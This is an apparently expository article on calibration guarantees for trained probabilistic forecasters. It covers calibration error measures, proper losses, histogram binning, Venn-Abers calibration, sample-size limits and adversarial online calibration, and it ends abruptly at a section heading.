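# Calibration guarantees for trained forecasters with limited compute and data

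## What a calibration guarantee promises

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome will become known. For example, it might give a 30 percent chance of rain in Denver tomorrow or a 0.8 probability that a borrower will default. A forecaster is anything that outputs such numbers, whether a meteorologist, a formula or a neural network. A single forecast is hard to grade, because 30 percent is compatible with both rain and no rain, but a long record of forecasts is easier to grade. A forecaster is calibrated when, for every probability p it uses, the events it gives probability p happen about a fraction p of the time.

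A calibration guarantee is a theorem that, if the data and the forecaster meet certain conditions, the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies stays below some bound. Such theorems come from online learning, statistics and mathematical logic. Most concern idealized forecasters, and it is not at all obvious how well they apply to a neural network or language model trained with limited data and compute.

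*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes the basic test. We group days by the forecast probability of rain, putting all the days with a forecast close to 30 percent in one group, for example, and plot the proportion of rainy days in each group against the forecast. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The test doesn't require a "true" chance of rain for a particular day, which Dawid doubted anyone could determine. It also doesn't check coherence, the separate requirement that the forecaster's probabilities could all come from one probability distribution.

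In symbols, let $x$ be whatever the forecaster sees (pressure, humidity, yesterday's weather), $p(x)$ the forecast, and $y$ the outcome, 1 for rain and 0 for none. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a forecaster perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x)=v]=v$$

for every value $v$ that it outputs. Real forecasters miss, and the usual measure of the miss is expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between a stated probability and the frequency of the event given that statement:

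$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid p(x)]-p(x)\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 40 days out of 100 and a 20 percent chance on the other 60, and it rains on 22 of the 40 and 15 of the 60. The observed frequencies are 55 and 25 percent, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the days gives an expected calibration error of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09. Work on day-by-day forecasting usually sums the gaps over the days instead of averaging them, which gives the cumulative calibration error. Here the forecaster predicted 6 too many rainy days at 70 percent and 3 too few at 20 percent, so the cumulative error is 9 days.

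### Calibration is not accuracy

It rained on 37 of those 100 days. A forecaster who had said 37 percent every morning would have had an expected calibration error of zero, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone choose a dry day. A forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is perfectly calibrated. Dawid mentioned this problem in passing. Gopalan and Hu list it among the limitations of calibration, since the base-rate forecaster and the best possible forecaster both pass the test.

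Telling them apart takes a loss, a penalty computed from each forecast and its outcome, and some penalties are bad choices. If the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the penalty is the plain distance $|y-p|$, the expected penalty works out at $0.7-0.4p$. That is lowest at $p=1$, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. A proper loss has no such defect: its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. Squared loss, $(y-p)^2$, also known as the Brier score, is the standard example. When the true probability is $q$, its expected value is

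$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only the left-hand term, which is zero when $p=q$. The other common proper loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If it rains, the log loss is 0.36 for a forecast of 0.7, 4.6 for a forecast of 0.01, and infinite for a forecast of 0, whereas squared loss never exceeds 1. This difference matters because many theorems need a bounded loss.

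*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares forecasters in a toy climate where it rains every other day. The last column of the table is the squared loss, and the two columns before it split that loss into parts.

| Forecast on rainy / dry days | Expected calibration error | Calibration part | Refinement part | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% (base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
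| 75% / 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 75 percent on every rainy day and 25 percent on every dry day is badly miscalibrated, but still has only a quarter of the base-rate forecaster's squared loss because the forecasts perfectly separate the two kinds of day.

The split follows from the formula for squared loss. Let $f$ be the frequency of rain on the days that share a forecast $v$. With $f$ in place of $q$, the average loss on those days is $(v-f)^2+f(1-f)$. Averaged over all the forecasts, the first term is the calibration part, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster, and the second is the refinement part, which measures how mixed the groups are. For the forecaster who said 70 and 20 percent, the calibration part is 0.0105 and the refinement part is 0.2115, for a squared loss of 0.222. The base-rate forecaster's loss over the same 100 days is 0.37 × 0.63,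 or about 0.233. So the miscalibrated forecaster has the lower loss, and nearly all of it comes from days it failed to tell apart. Relabelling its forecasts as 55 and 25 percent would remove the 0.0105, but those frequencies aren't known until the 100 days are over.

Foster and Hart treat a low refinement part as the mark of expertise. How low it can go depends on the weather. If each day's rain is an independent coin flip, every forecaster's refinement part ends up near 0.25. If rain tends to come in spells of exactly two days, a forecaster who has noticed this can pick out days on which rain is 90 percent likely, and on those days the refinement part falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Foster and Hart (2026) later prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the same split holds for every proper loss, not just squared loss, with different formulas for the two parts.

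### Taking forecasts at face value

Calibration is still worth wanting because most people who use a forecast see only the number. Gopalan and Hu consider someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by being without one in the rain. If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with an umbrella and $0.9p$ without, so carrying one is best whenever $p$ is at least 0.1. If the forecaster is calibrated, this person can apply the rule directly to the forecast. It rains on a fraction $v$ of the days with forecast $v$, so the action that is best for a true probability of $v$ is also best on those days taken together. The same argument works for any set of actions and payoffs. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if taking the forecast at face value is the best way to use it for every possible decision, the forecaster must be calibrated.

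A miscalibrated forecaster causes its users avoidable losses. Suppose it forecasts a 5 percent chance of rain on days when it rains 20 percent of the time. A user who trusts the forecast leaves the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 0.18 per day, compared with 0.08 for carrying it. The difference is a form of regret, the loss that the user could have avoided by interpreting the same forecasts better.

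Perdomo and Recht (*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, 2025) see little use for calibration beyond communication, where it gives people a shared reading of what 70 percent means. Höltgen (*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026) replies that calibrated forecasts also let a user work out in advance how well a policy will do in total over a set of days, and so choose between policies. That seems right for someone whose stakes are the same every day, but the argument weakens when the stakes vary. Suppose half the days with a 30 percent forecast are windy, and rain falls on 50 percent of the windy days and 10 percent of the calm ones. The forecast is calibrated, but someone who takes an umbrella only in calm weather, because wind wrecks it, is acting on a number three times the actual frequency of rain on those days.

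### Trained forecasters and their data

A neural network with a fixed layout defines a family of functions from inputs to probabilities, one for each setting of its parameters, which often number in the billions. Training searches for a setting with a low average loss on past cases with known outcomes. For a language model, the loss is normally log loss, and the event being forecast is which word or fragment of a word comes next. Calibration is not part of the objective. Gopalan and Hu describe an ideal version of training that finds the function in the family with the lowest expected loss over all the cases that might arise. Actual training uses a sample of those cases and stops when the compute budget runs out. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) names limited data and limited computation as two reasons a trained model's probabilities may not match observed frequencies,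 and adds that outsiders often cannot inspect how a proprietary model produces them.

After training, developers usually fix the parameters and put the model to use. A trained forecaster in that condition is a frozen model. Dawid's weather forecaster works differently: each day's forecast draws on everything up to that day, including how the earlier forecasts turned out. Dawid contrasts this with handing in a forecast for every day of the coming year on 31 December and then retiring. A frozen model falls somewhere between. It receives fresh measurements every morning, but a thousand dry days after forecasts of 70 percent leave its parameters exactly as they were. (If someone includes past outcomes in the input, as users of language models can, the forecasts may change in response. The function that produces them does not.)

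Guarantees also differ in what they assume about the data. Most of the theory uses one of two settings, which Roth calls batch and sequential in *Uncertain*, a textbook draft. In the batch setting, the training cases and the cases used to judge the forecaster are all independent draws from one fixed probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outcomes. In the sequential setting, the data arrive in rounds, numbered 1 to T. In each round an adversary picks an input and an outcome, the forecaster sees the input and gives its forecast, and then the outcome is revealed. The adversary is a way of assuming nothing about the data, so a guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence. In Roth's version the adversary commits to the outcome before the forecast is made, but Perdomo and Recht let it choose after seeing the forecast, which makes the forecaster's task harder.

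The batch setting assumes that the future resembles the past. The sequential setting does not, so its guarantees cover only the T rounds already played, not the next one. Perdomo and Recht stress that proving an algorithm did well on a sequence is different from believing that the sequence will continue in the same way.

### Four questions for any guarantee

A reader who meets a calibration theorem can place it by asking:

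1. For which data does it hold?
2. In which measure of error?
3. After how many outcomes?
4. At what computing cost?

Two very small guarantees, both weaker than calibration, show how the questions work. Roth considers someone who takes an existing model and n independent cases, computes the average outcome minus the average forecast, and adds that difference to every forecast from then on. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average forecast and the average outcome over the whole distribution then differ by at most

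$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.086 with 1,000 cases and 0.027 with 10,000. It assumes the cases are drawn independently and applies to the gap between two averages, which takes one pass through the cases to compute.

Perdomo and Recht use the same measure in the sequential setting. Their forecaster gives a rain probability of 0 on the first day, then 1 after a rainy day and 0 after a dry one. The sum of its forecasts differs from the number of rainy days by at most one, so over T days its average forecast differs from the fraction of rainy days by at most 1/T. After 1,000 days the gap is at most 0.001 for any sequence of outcomes, and the forecaster needs almost no computation.

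This guarantee is hard to improve on in terms of data, number of outcomes and compute. But in the climate where it rains every other day, the same forecaster says 0 percent before every rainy day and 100 percent before every dry one. Its expected calibration error and squared loss are both 1, the worst possible value. The guarantee still holds, even though the forecasts are worse than useless, because the measure compares only the average forecast with the average outcome. Most measures in serious use are stricter than this one but less strict than expected calibration error. Smooth calibration error, for instance, counts only patterns in the errors that vary slowly with the forecast.

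The number of outcomes a guarantee requires is worth checking as carefully as the measure of calibration it uses. Dawid's definition refers to a conceptually infinite run of days, and a guarantee about such a run may put no limit on the error after any particular number of days. The computation required can be just as unclear, because a proof that a good forecasting strategy exists does not necessarily provide a practical way to compute the next forecast.

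## Measuring calibration from finitely many outcomes

Calibration is easiest to check for a frozen model in the batch setting, where cases are independent draws from one distribution. Even then, expected calibration error is hard to measure, because a tiny change in the forecasts can change it a lot, and for a typical neural network no finite number of outcomes is enough to estimate it without further assumptions.

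### A jump from 0 to 0.49

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally likely cases, one where the outcome is always 0 and one where it is always 1. For instance, suppose that in a valley it never rains in an east wind and always rains in a west wind, and the two winds are equally common. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day is calibrated. Another says 49 percent in an east wind and 51 percent in a west wind. These forecasts are slightly closer to the truth, but their expected calibration error is 0.49, because it rains on none of the 49 percent days and all of the 51 percent days.

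Most people who report a real model's calibration error group nearby forecasts into bins, as Dawid did, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event. In the valley, the result depends on the number of bins. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 50 percent, which separates the two forecasts and gives an error of 0.49. With 11 bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin, where the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 50 percent, so the error is 0. Błasiok and colleagues cite two experimental studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

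### Forecasts that never repeat

A neural network with a continuous output rarely gives exactly the same probability twice. In a sample of 1,000 cases, each forecast then has a single outcome, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider applying the formula anyway. Suppose the true chance of rain varies evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster states it exactly each day. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the calculated error is never below 1/3 and averages about 0.48. If the forecaster says 50 percent every day instead, the calculated error over 1,000 days is typically about 0.013, so choosing the model with the lower error would mean choosing the uninformative one.

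A better formula can't fix this. Suppose a model's forecasts of rain are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. In one world, each outcome is drawn independently and is 1 (rain) with probability equal to the forecast, so the model is calibrated. In a second world, the outcome for each possible forecast value was drawn once, with that same probability, and then fixed, so that it rains every time the forecast is 0.51372, for example. The frequency of rain given the forecast is then always 0 or 1, and the expected calibration error is about 0.49. Without prior knowledge of the fixed outcomes, a record in which no forecast repeats is equally probable in both worlds, so no calculation on the record can tell them apart.

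*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version for the squared error, $\mathbb{E}\,(\mathbb{E}[y\mid f(x)]-f(x))^2$, where $f(x)$ is the model's forecast. If the model can output every value in some interval around $c$, then for any estimator and any sample size there are distributions on which the estimator's average differs from the true error by $c(1-c)/2$, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it. At $c=0.5$ this difference is 0.125. This matches the two-worlds example, where the squared error for forecasts near 0.5 is 0 in one world and 0.25 in the other, so any single estimate is at least 0.125 away from one of them.

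The same obstacle limits recalibration, which corrects a model's forecasts with a function fitted to held-out outcomes. Two popular methods, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, pass each forecast through a smooth increasing curve with one or two fitted parameters. Such a curve never merges two different forecasts, so the corrected model has as many distinct outputs as before. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that no method of this kind can guarantee, for every distribution, that calibration error shrinks to zero as the held-out data grow. Likewise, if a method's confidence intervals for the true frequency at each forecast are valid at the 95 percent level for every distribution, their average width is at least 0.45 on some distributions.

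These are worst-case results, and the example of the old coin flips is strange because its frequency of rain jumps between 0 and 1 as the forecast changes in the fifth decimal place. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) find in *T-Cal* that miscalibration can be detected only when the event's frequency varies smoothly enough with the forecast, and they build a test that is optimal under that condition.

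Chatterjee and Barber propose an estimate that shows the role of the assumption clearly. They sort the cases by forecast, multiply each case's error $y-f(x)$ by that of the next case, and average the products. If forecasts around 0.7 are all 0.1 too high, neighbouring errors there each average −0.1, so their products average 0.01. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. The estimate's expected value never exceeds the squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount the calibration gap rises and falls as the forecast goes from 0 to 1.

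A high value is therefore evidence of miscalibration whatever the distribution. With 10,000 outcomes, forecasts near 0.5 and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, their finite-sample test rejects calibration when the estimate exceeds about 0.01, roughly the value that a gap of 0.1 at every forecast would produce. A low value is reassuring only if we assume that $V$ is modest. Chatterjee and Barber consider this assumption mild because standard classifiers learn smooth or monotone functions. It seems plausible, but it concerns the outcomes as well as the model.

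### Measures that a sample can estimate

Another response is to measure something else. Błasiok and colleagues ask how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. They define the distance from calibration of a model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-g(x)|.$$

In the valley, the forecaster who says 49 and 51 percent is 0.01 from calibration, because each forecast is only one percentage point from 50 percent, and saying 50 percent every day would be calibrated. Small changes in the forecasts now change the measure only slightly.

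The distance depends on more than the forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster says 49 percent on half the days and 51 percent on the other half, and it rains on half the days in each group. If the days in a group are indistinguishable, each a coin flip, the only calibrated alternative is to forecast 50 percent every day, at a distance of 0.01. But if the available measurements show which days will be wet, a closer alternative is to raise the forecast to 51 percent on 1 percent of the days in the lower group, all of them wet, and lower it to 49 percent on as many dry days in the upper group. It then rains on 49 percent of the days in the lower group and 51 percent of those in the upper group, so the forecasts are calibrated. This changes 1 percent of the forecasts by 0.02, a distance of 0.0002, even though the original record of forecasts and outcomes is the same in both situations.

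Calibration distance is hard to compute or estimate even when the inputs are visible. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even from a full description of the distribution, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Estimating it from samples to within $\epsilon$ takes a number of cases that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is too many to collect for a model that takes images or text. But about $1/\epsilon^3$ cases are enough for a one-sided guarantee that the distance calculated on the sample doesn't exceed the true distance by more than $\epsilon$.

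Smooth calibration error avoids these difficulties. Attach a weight $w$ between −1 and 1 to every forecast value, and require that the weights of two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts themselves. The smooth calibration error is the largest average of weight times error that any such choice can achieve:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,w(f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,].$$

Without the limit on how fast $w$ can change, the average would be largest with $w = +1$ wherever the forecasts are too low and $w = -1$ wherever they are too high, and it would equal the expected calibration error. With the limit, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02. In the valley the average is $0.245\,(w(0.51)-w(0.49))$, so the smooth calibration error is 0.245 × 0.02, or about 0.005.

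Błasiok and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance from calibration compatible with the forecasts and outcomes. The true distance may be larger, but it is at most four times the square root of that smallest distance. No measure based on forecasts and outcomes alone can do fundamentally better. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that improving on the square-root bound for the largest compatible distance requires a sample size that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct forecasts.

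Estimating smooth calibration error to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ outcomes. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, study a yes-or-no version of this problem. Given $n$ forecasts and their outcomes, an algorithm must, with probability at least $2/3$, answer "yes" if the model is perfectly calibrated and "no" if its smallest compatible distance from calibration is at least $\epsilon$. Repeating the test on fresh data and taking a majority vote raises this probability. They prove that the problem is impossible to solve when $\epsilon$ is below some constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, and give an algorithm that reaches this limit in time proportional to $n\log^2 n$. Similar tests based on several common versions of expected calibration error, including binned ones, need at least about $1/\epsilon^{2.5}$ outcomes. Ignoring constants,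 that is 100,000 outcomes instead of 10,000 at $\epsilon=0.01$.

Hartline and colleagues reach the same statistical limit in linear time with a simpler calculation. For each threshold between 0 and 1, they add up the errors of all the cases with forecasts below it, do the same for the rest, and square the two sums. The measure is the total of the two squares divided by $n^2$, averaged over all thresholds. Its expected value is the same expression with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, plus a noise term that the forecasts don't affect. Stating the true probabilities therefore gives the lowest expected score. Hartline and colleagues observe that no earlier calibration measure had this property, because replacing all the forecasts in a sample with their average never increased the measured error.

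### What smooth calibration error misses

A small smooth calibration error is less useful to someone who has to make a decision. Gopalan and colleagues reverse the forecasts in the two-case example. In the valley, the forecast becomes 51 percent in an east wind and 49 percent in a west wind. The smooth calibration error is still about 0.005, but anyone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 percent makes the wrong choice every day. The expected calibration error is 0.51, which is high enough to reveal the problem.

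They also analyze a remedy, which is to add random noise of up to $\pm\sigma$ to each forecast before using it. For any bounded proper loss, reinterpreting the noisy forecasts can then reduce the loss by at most a constant times $\sigma+\mathrm{smCE}/\sigma$. In the valley, noise of seven points either way would hide the two-point difference, and the umbrella carrier would be wrong about half the time instead of always. This is an improvement, but the noise discards information that could have made every choice correct.

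*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called cutoff calibration error. For each interval of forecasts, it averages the error $y-f(x)$ over all cases, counting cases outside the interval as zero, and then takes the largest absolute value across intervals. It is 0.255 for the reversed forecaster. Estimating it from $n$ samples gives an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a choice between two actions, the loss from taking forecasts at face value exceeds that of the best monotone rule by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. A monotone rule never switches back as the forecast rises, which excludes rules such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent.

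According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), protection against every possible reinterpretation requires raising the cutoff error to a power of at most 2/3, which slows estimation from $1/\sqrt{n}$ to $1/n^{1/3}$. With 10,000 outcomes, the scale of the error rises from 0.01 to about 0.046. The same paper introduces SCDL, a measure that can be estimated from samples for every distribution and that gives this protection, provided the user passes the forecast through a simple response rule instead of taking it at face value.

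### Histogram binning

The alternative to changing the measure is to change the forecaster. If a model has only ten possible outputs, every output soon has plenty of outcomes to go with it, and the impossibility results no longer apply. Histogram binning is the standard way to make this change:

1. Set aside $n$ cases with known outcomes that played no part in training.
2. Sort them by the model's forecast and cut the list into $B$ groups of nearly equal size. The forecasts at the cuts become the boundaries of the bins.
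3. In each bin, calculate the fraction of cases in which the event happened, leaving out the cases that lie on the boundaries.
4. From then on, find the bin into which the model's forecast falls and output that bin's fraction instead.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the set-aside cases, all the new outputs are simultaneously within

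$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2\,(\lfloor n/B\rfloor-1)}}$$

of the true frequencies for their bins. The expected calibration error of the new forecaster is then at most $\varepsilon$ too. The result holds for any original model and any distribution, as long as the cases are independent draws from it. (It also assumes that forecasts don't tie, which a little randomization can ensure.)

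The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper bound of $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ on the probability that the average of $m$ independent outcomes differs from its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more. Gupta and Ramdas show that using the same cases to place the boundaries and to calculate the fractions preserves independence, because once the boundary forecasts are fixed, the remaining cases in a bin behave like fresh independent draws from that bin. Allowing each bin a failure probability of $\alpha/B$ gives the formula.

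For a single bin, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of $\varepsilon$ at 95 percent confidence when $n\ge\ln(40)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. That is about 740 outcomes for a margin of 0.05 and 18,400, or 25 times as many, for a margin of 0.01. The table gives approximate totals for more bins.

| Number of bins | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.05 | Margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 740 | 18,400 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 300,000 |
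| 100 | 42,000 | 166,000 | 4.1 million |

Real data usually require fewer cases than the worst case does. Gupta and Ramdas tested the method on records of 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom defaulted. They used ten bins and required the forecast for a random new customer to be within 0.1 of its bin's true default frequency with probability 0.9. Their theory requires 1,500 cases for this, but 500 were enough in the experiment. An earlier analysis, which used separate cases to set the bin boundaries and to calculate the fraction of defaults in each bin, had required about 17,500.

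Binning reduces resolution. Customers whose original forecasts were 12 and 18 percent may both get 15 percent after binning, so the refinement part of the squared loss can rise. Gupta and Ramdas suggest about 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, and describe the choice as subjective.

The guarantee also applies only to the new forecaster. Binning a continuous model's forecasts only to measure its error tends to understate that error, because forecasts that are too high can cancel out forecasts in the same bin that are too low. Błasiok and colleagues recommend adding the width of the widest bin to the binned error, which gives a valid upper bound on the distance from calibration. With ten equal-width bins, this bound is always at least 0.1. Noise, by contrast, tends to inflate the measured error. If a calibrated model's forecasts are all close to 0.5, the measured error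 with 1,000 outcomes averages about 0.04 with 10 equally filled bins and 0.12 with 100.

### Two answers for each case

With little data, the fraction in a bin may be far from the true probability, and a single number doesn't show this. Venn calibration, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, outputs a set of probabilities instead. The Venn-Abers version uses isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the outcomes, and the steps serve as the bins. For each new case, it adds the case to the held-out data with an assumed outcome of 0, refits the step function and records the fitted probability for that case. It then repeats this with an assumed outcome of 1 and outputs both probabilities as the forecast.

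One of the two pretended outcomes must be the real one. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2025) shows that the probability from the refit with the real outcome is perfectly calibrated at any sample size. The paper also extends the method from probabilities to other kinds of prediction. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information and is a slightly weaker assumption than independence.

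The result is weaker than it sounds because nobody knows which of the two numbers is the calibrated one until the outcome arrives, and because the calibration holds on average over many possible held-out sets, not necessarily for the one in hand. Suppose a plain Venn method has a single bin with 9 earlier cases, 3 of which were events. Its two answers are 0.3 and 0.4. With 999 cases and 333 events, they are 0.333 and 0.334. If every case had a bin to itself, the answers would always be 0 and 1, which satisfies the theorem but gives no information about the outcome. The gap between the two numbers is still a useful sign of how much uncertainty remains given the data.

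### Correlated outcomes

All these sample sizes assume independent outcomes, or something close to it. Suppose someone checks a rain model on 100 well-separated days at 100 weather stations in the same region. That makes 10,000 outcomes, but when it rains at one station it usually rains at the others. If the outcomes come in groups of $m$, with correlation $\rho$ between any two in the same group and none between groups, the variance of their average is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be under independence. The effective sample size is therefore

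$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 outcomes are worth about 198 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 920. Adding stations hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.5, 100 days of outcomes can't be worth more than 200 independent ones, however many stations there are.

The effective sample size is an approximation, and in practice $\rho$ is itself an estimate. A safer method is to treat each day's average over the stations as one observation and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 days. The margin at 95 percent confidence is then 0.136, ten times the 0.0136 that 10,000 independent outcomes would give. The same caution applies to a language model that answers 50 questions about one election, or a credit model whose borrowers all live through the same recession. (Changes in the data after training, which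 a later section covers, break the assumption in a different way.)

### Rare events

The margins so far are absolute, and an absolute margin can be nearly useless for rare events. A margin of 0.01 requires 18,400 outcomes, yet it is 100 times as large as a probability of one in 10,000. A model that forecasts one in a million for such an event understates its probability by a factor of 100, but this adds less than 0.0001 to the model's expected calibration error. Equal-sized bins worsen the problem, because the lowest of ten bins holds a tenth of all cases and may mix forecasts of one in a million with forecasts of one in a hundred.

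Sharper bounds exist when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1. If an event has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This stays above 5 percent until $p$ reaches about $3/n$, because $\ln 20$ is about 3. After 1,000 trials without an event, the probability is therefore below 0.003 with 95 percent confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.043. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a bound for binned forecasts whose margin depends on the variance of the outcomes in each bin, so it also tightens near 0 and 1. For a single bin with no events in 1,000 cases, the margin is about 0.012, which is looser than 0.003 but also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

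Even the sharpest of these bounds requires a lot of data. Supporting a forecast of one in a million takes about 3 million independent outcomes with no events. Once events occur, precision depends on the number of events, not the number of forecasts. Estimating a small probability to within 20 percent of its value takes roughly 100 events, or a million outcomes if the probability is one in 10,000. When too few outcomes are available, checks that need none, such as tests of coherence, become more attractive, but they reveal little about calibration, as a later section explains.

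Rare events also tend to come in clusters, which can make the limit from the $3/n$ rule useless. If defaults happen mainly in recessions, 1,000 borrowers observed in one calm year are closer to one observation than to 1,000. A lender who sees no defaults among them therefore cannot use the rule to conclude that the annual default rate is below 0.3 percent.

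## Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

A lender who can't treat borrowers as independent and doubts that next year will resemble the last ten may prefer a guarantee that assumes nothing about the outcomes. Online learning, the study of algorithms that predict and learn one case at a time, offers such a guarantee. Researchers model forecasting as a game against an adversary who chooses the outcomes, and study how low the forecaster can keep its calibration error whatever the adversary does.

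The game is the sequential setting described earlier, except that both sides move at once. In round t of T, the forecaster chooses a probability $p_t$ while the adversary chooses the outcome $y_t$, and each then sees what the other chose. Both players may use the whole record of earlier rounds, and both may choose at random. The adversary may even know the forecaster's method in full, but can't see the result of a random draw until the forecaster announces it. The cumulative calibration error is

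$$\mathrm{Cal}_T=\sum_{p}\bigl|\,m_T(p)-p\,n_T(p)\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_T(p)$ is the number of days with forecast $p$ and $m_T(p)$ is the number of those days on which it rained. A guarantee is useful if it bounds $\mathrm{Cal}_T$ by something that grows more slowly than T.

### Forecasters that don't randomize

If the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, an adversary who knows the rule can work out each forecast in advance from the record so far. The adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. On days that share a forecast, the errors all have the same sign and never cancel, so the cumulative error over T days is at least T/2. For example, a forecaster who says 30 percent a hundred times gets a hundred rainy days, 70 more than forecast. Coarser grouping doesn't help, because even with only two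 groups, forecasts below 50 percent and all the rest, the errors within each group have the same sign.

This argument goes back to Oakes's one-page paper *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) and the comments on it. Dawid had proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian, who starts from a probability distribution over all weather sequences (a prior) and conditions it on each day's weather, is certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any prior would give calibration on every sequence, but did not rule it out. Oakes showed that none does by letting the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast is 50 percent or lower, the chance of rain is 50 points higher than the forecast, and otherwise it is 100 percent minus the forecast. It therefore rains on 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast and on 30 percent of the days with a 70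 percent forecast. Dawid's comment used the simpler threshold rule, which needs no randomness.

Schervish, in another comment, showed that every deterministic forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. Dawid answered that any computable Bayesian gives those sequences a total probability of zero, so they must be sparse in some sense. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, replies that they are topologically typical. However a sequence begins, the adversary can append a run of threshold-rule weather long enough to push the average error on the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days back to at least 0.25. But a topologically typical set of sequences can have probability zero. If a fair coin decides each day's weather, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated with probability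 one, even though the sequences on which it fails are topologically typical. Belot's result shows how easily an adversary can ruin a forecaster's calibration, but it gives little reason to expect failure in ordinary weather.

### Why randomizing helps

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can bring the average calibration error as close to zero as desired, whatever outcomes an adversary chooses. The paper appeared seven years after the technical report. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that many journals rejected it, saying the result "cannot be true".

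Suppose a forecaster uses only multiples of 10 percent. So far the 40 percent days have a surplus of three rainy days relative to the forecasts, and the 50 percent days have a deficit of three. Today the forecaster flips a fair coin to choose between 40 and 50 percent. If it rains, a forecast of 40 percent increases the surplus by 0.6, and a forecast of 50 percent reduces the deficit by 0.5. If it stays dry, a forecast of 40 percent reduces the surplus by 0.4, and a forecast of 50 percent increases the deficit by 0.5. Whether or not it rains, the expected increase in the cumulative error (the surplus plus the deficit) is 0.05, half the distance between the two forecasts. Without the coin, the adversary could see which forecast the rule gives and then choose the weather that adds at least 0.5 to the error.

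Randomizing helps only if the adversary must choose the weather before seeing the number drawn. Otherwise the adversary could return to the threshold rule. A finer grid reduces the 0.05 but spreads the days over more forecast values, each with its own chance fluctuations. How fast calibration error grows depends on the balance between these two effects.

### Hart's proof

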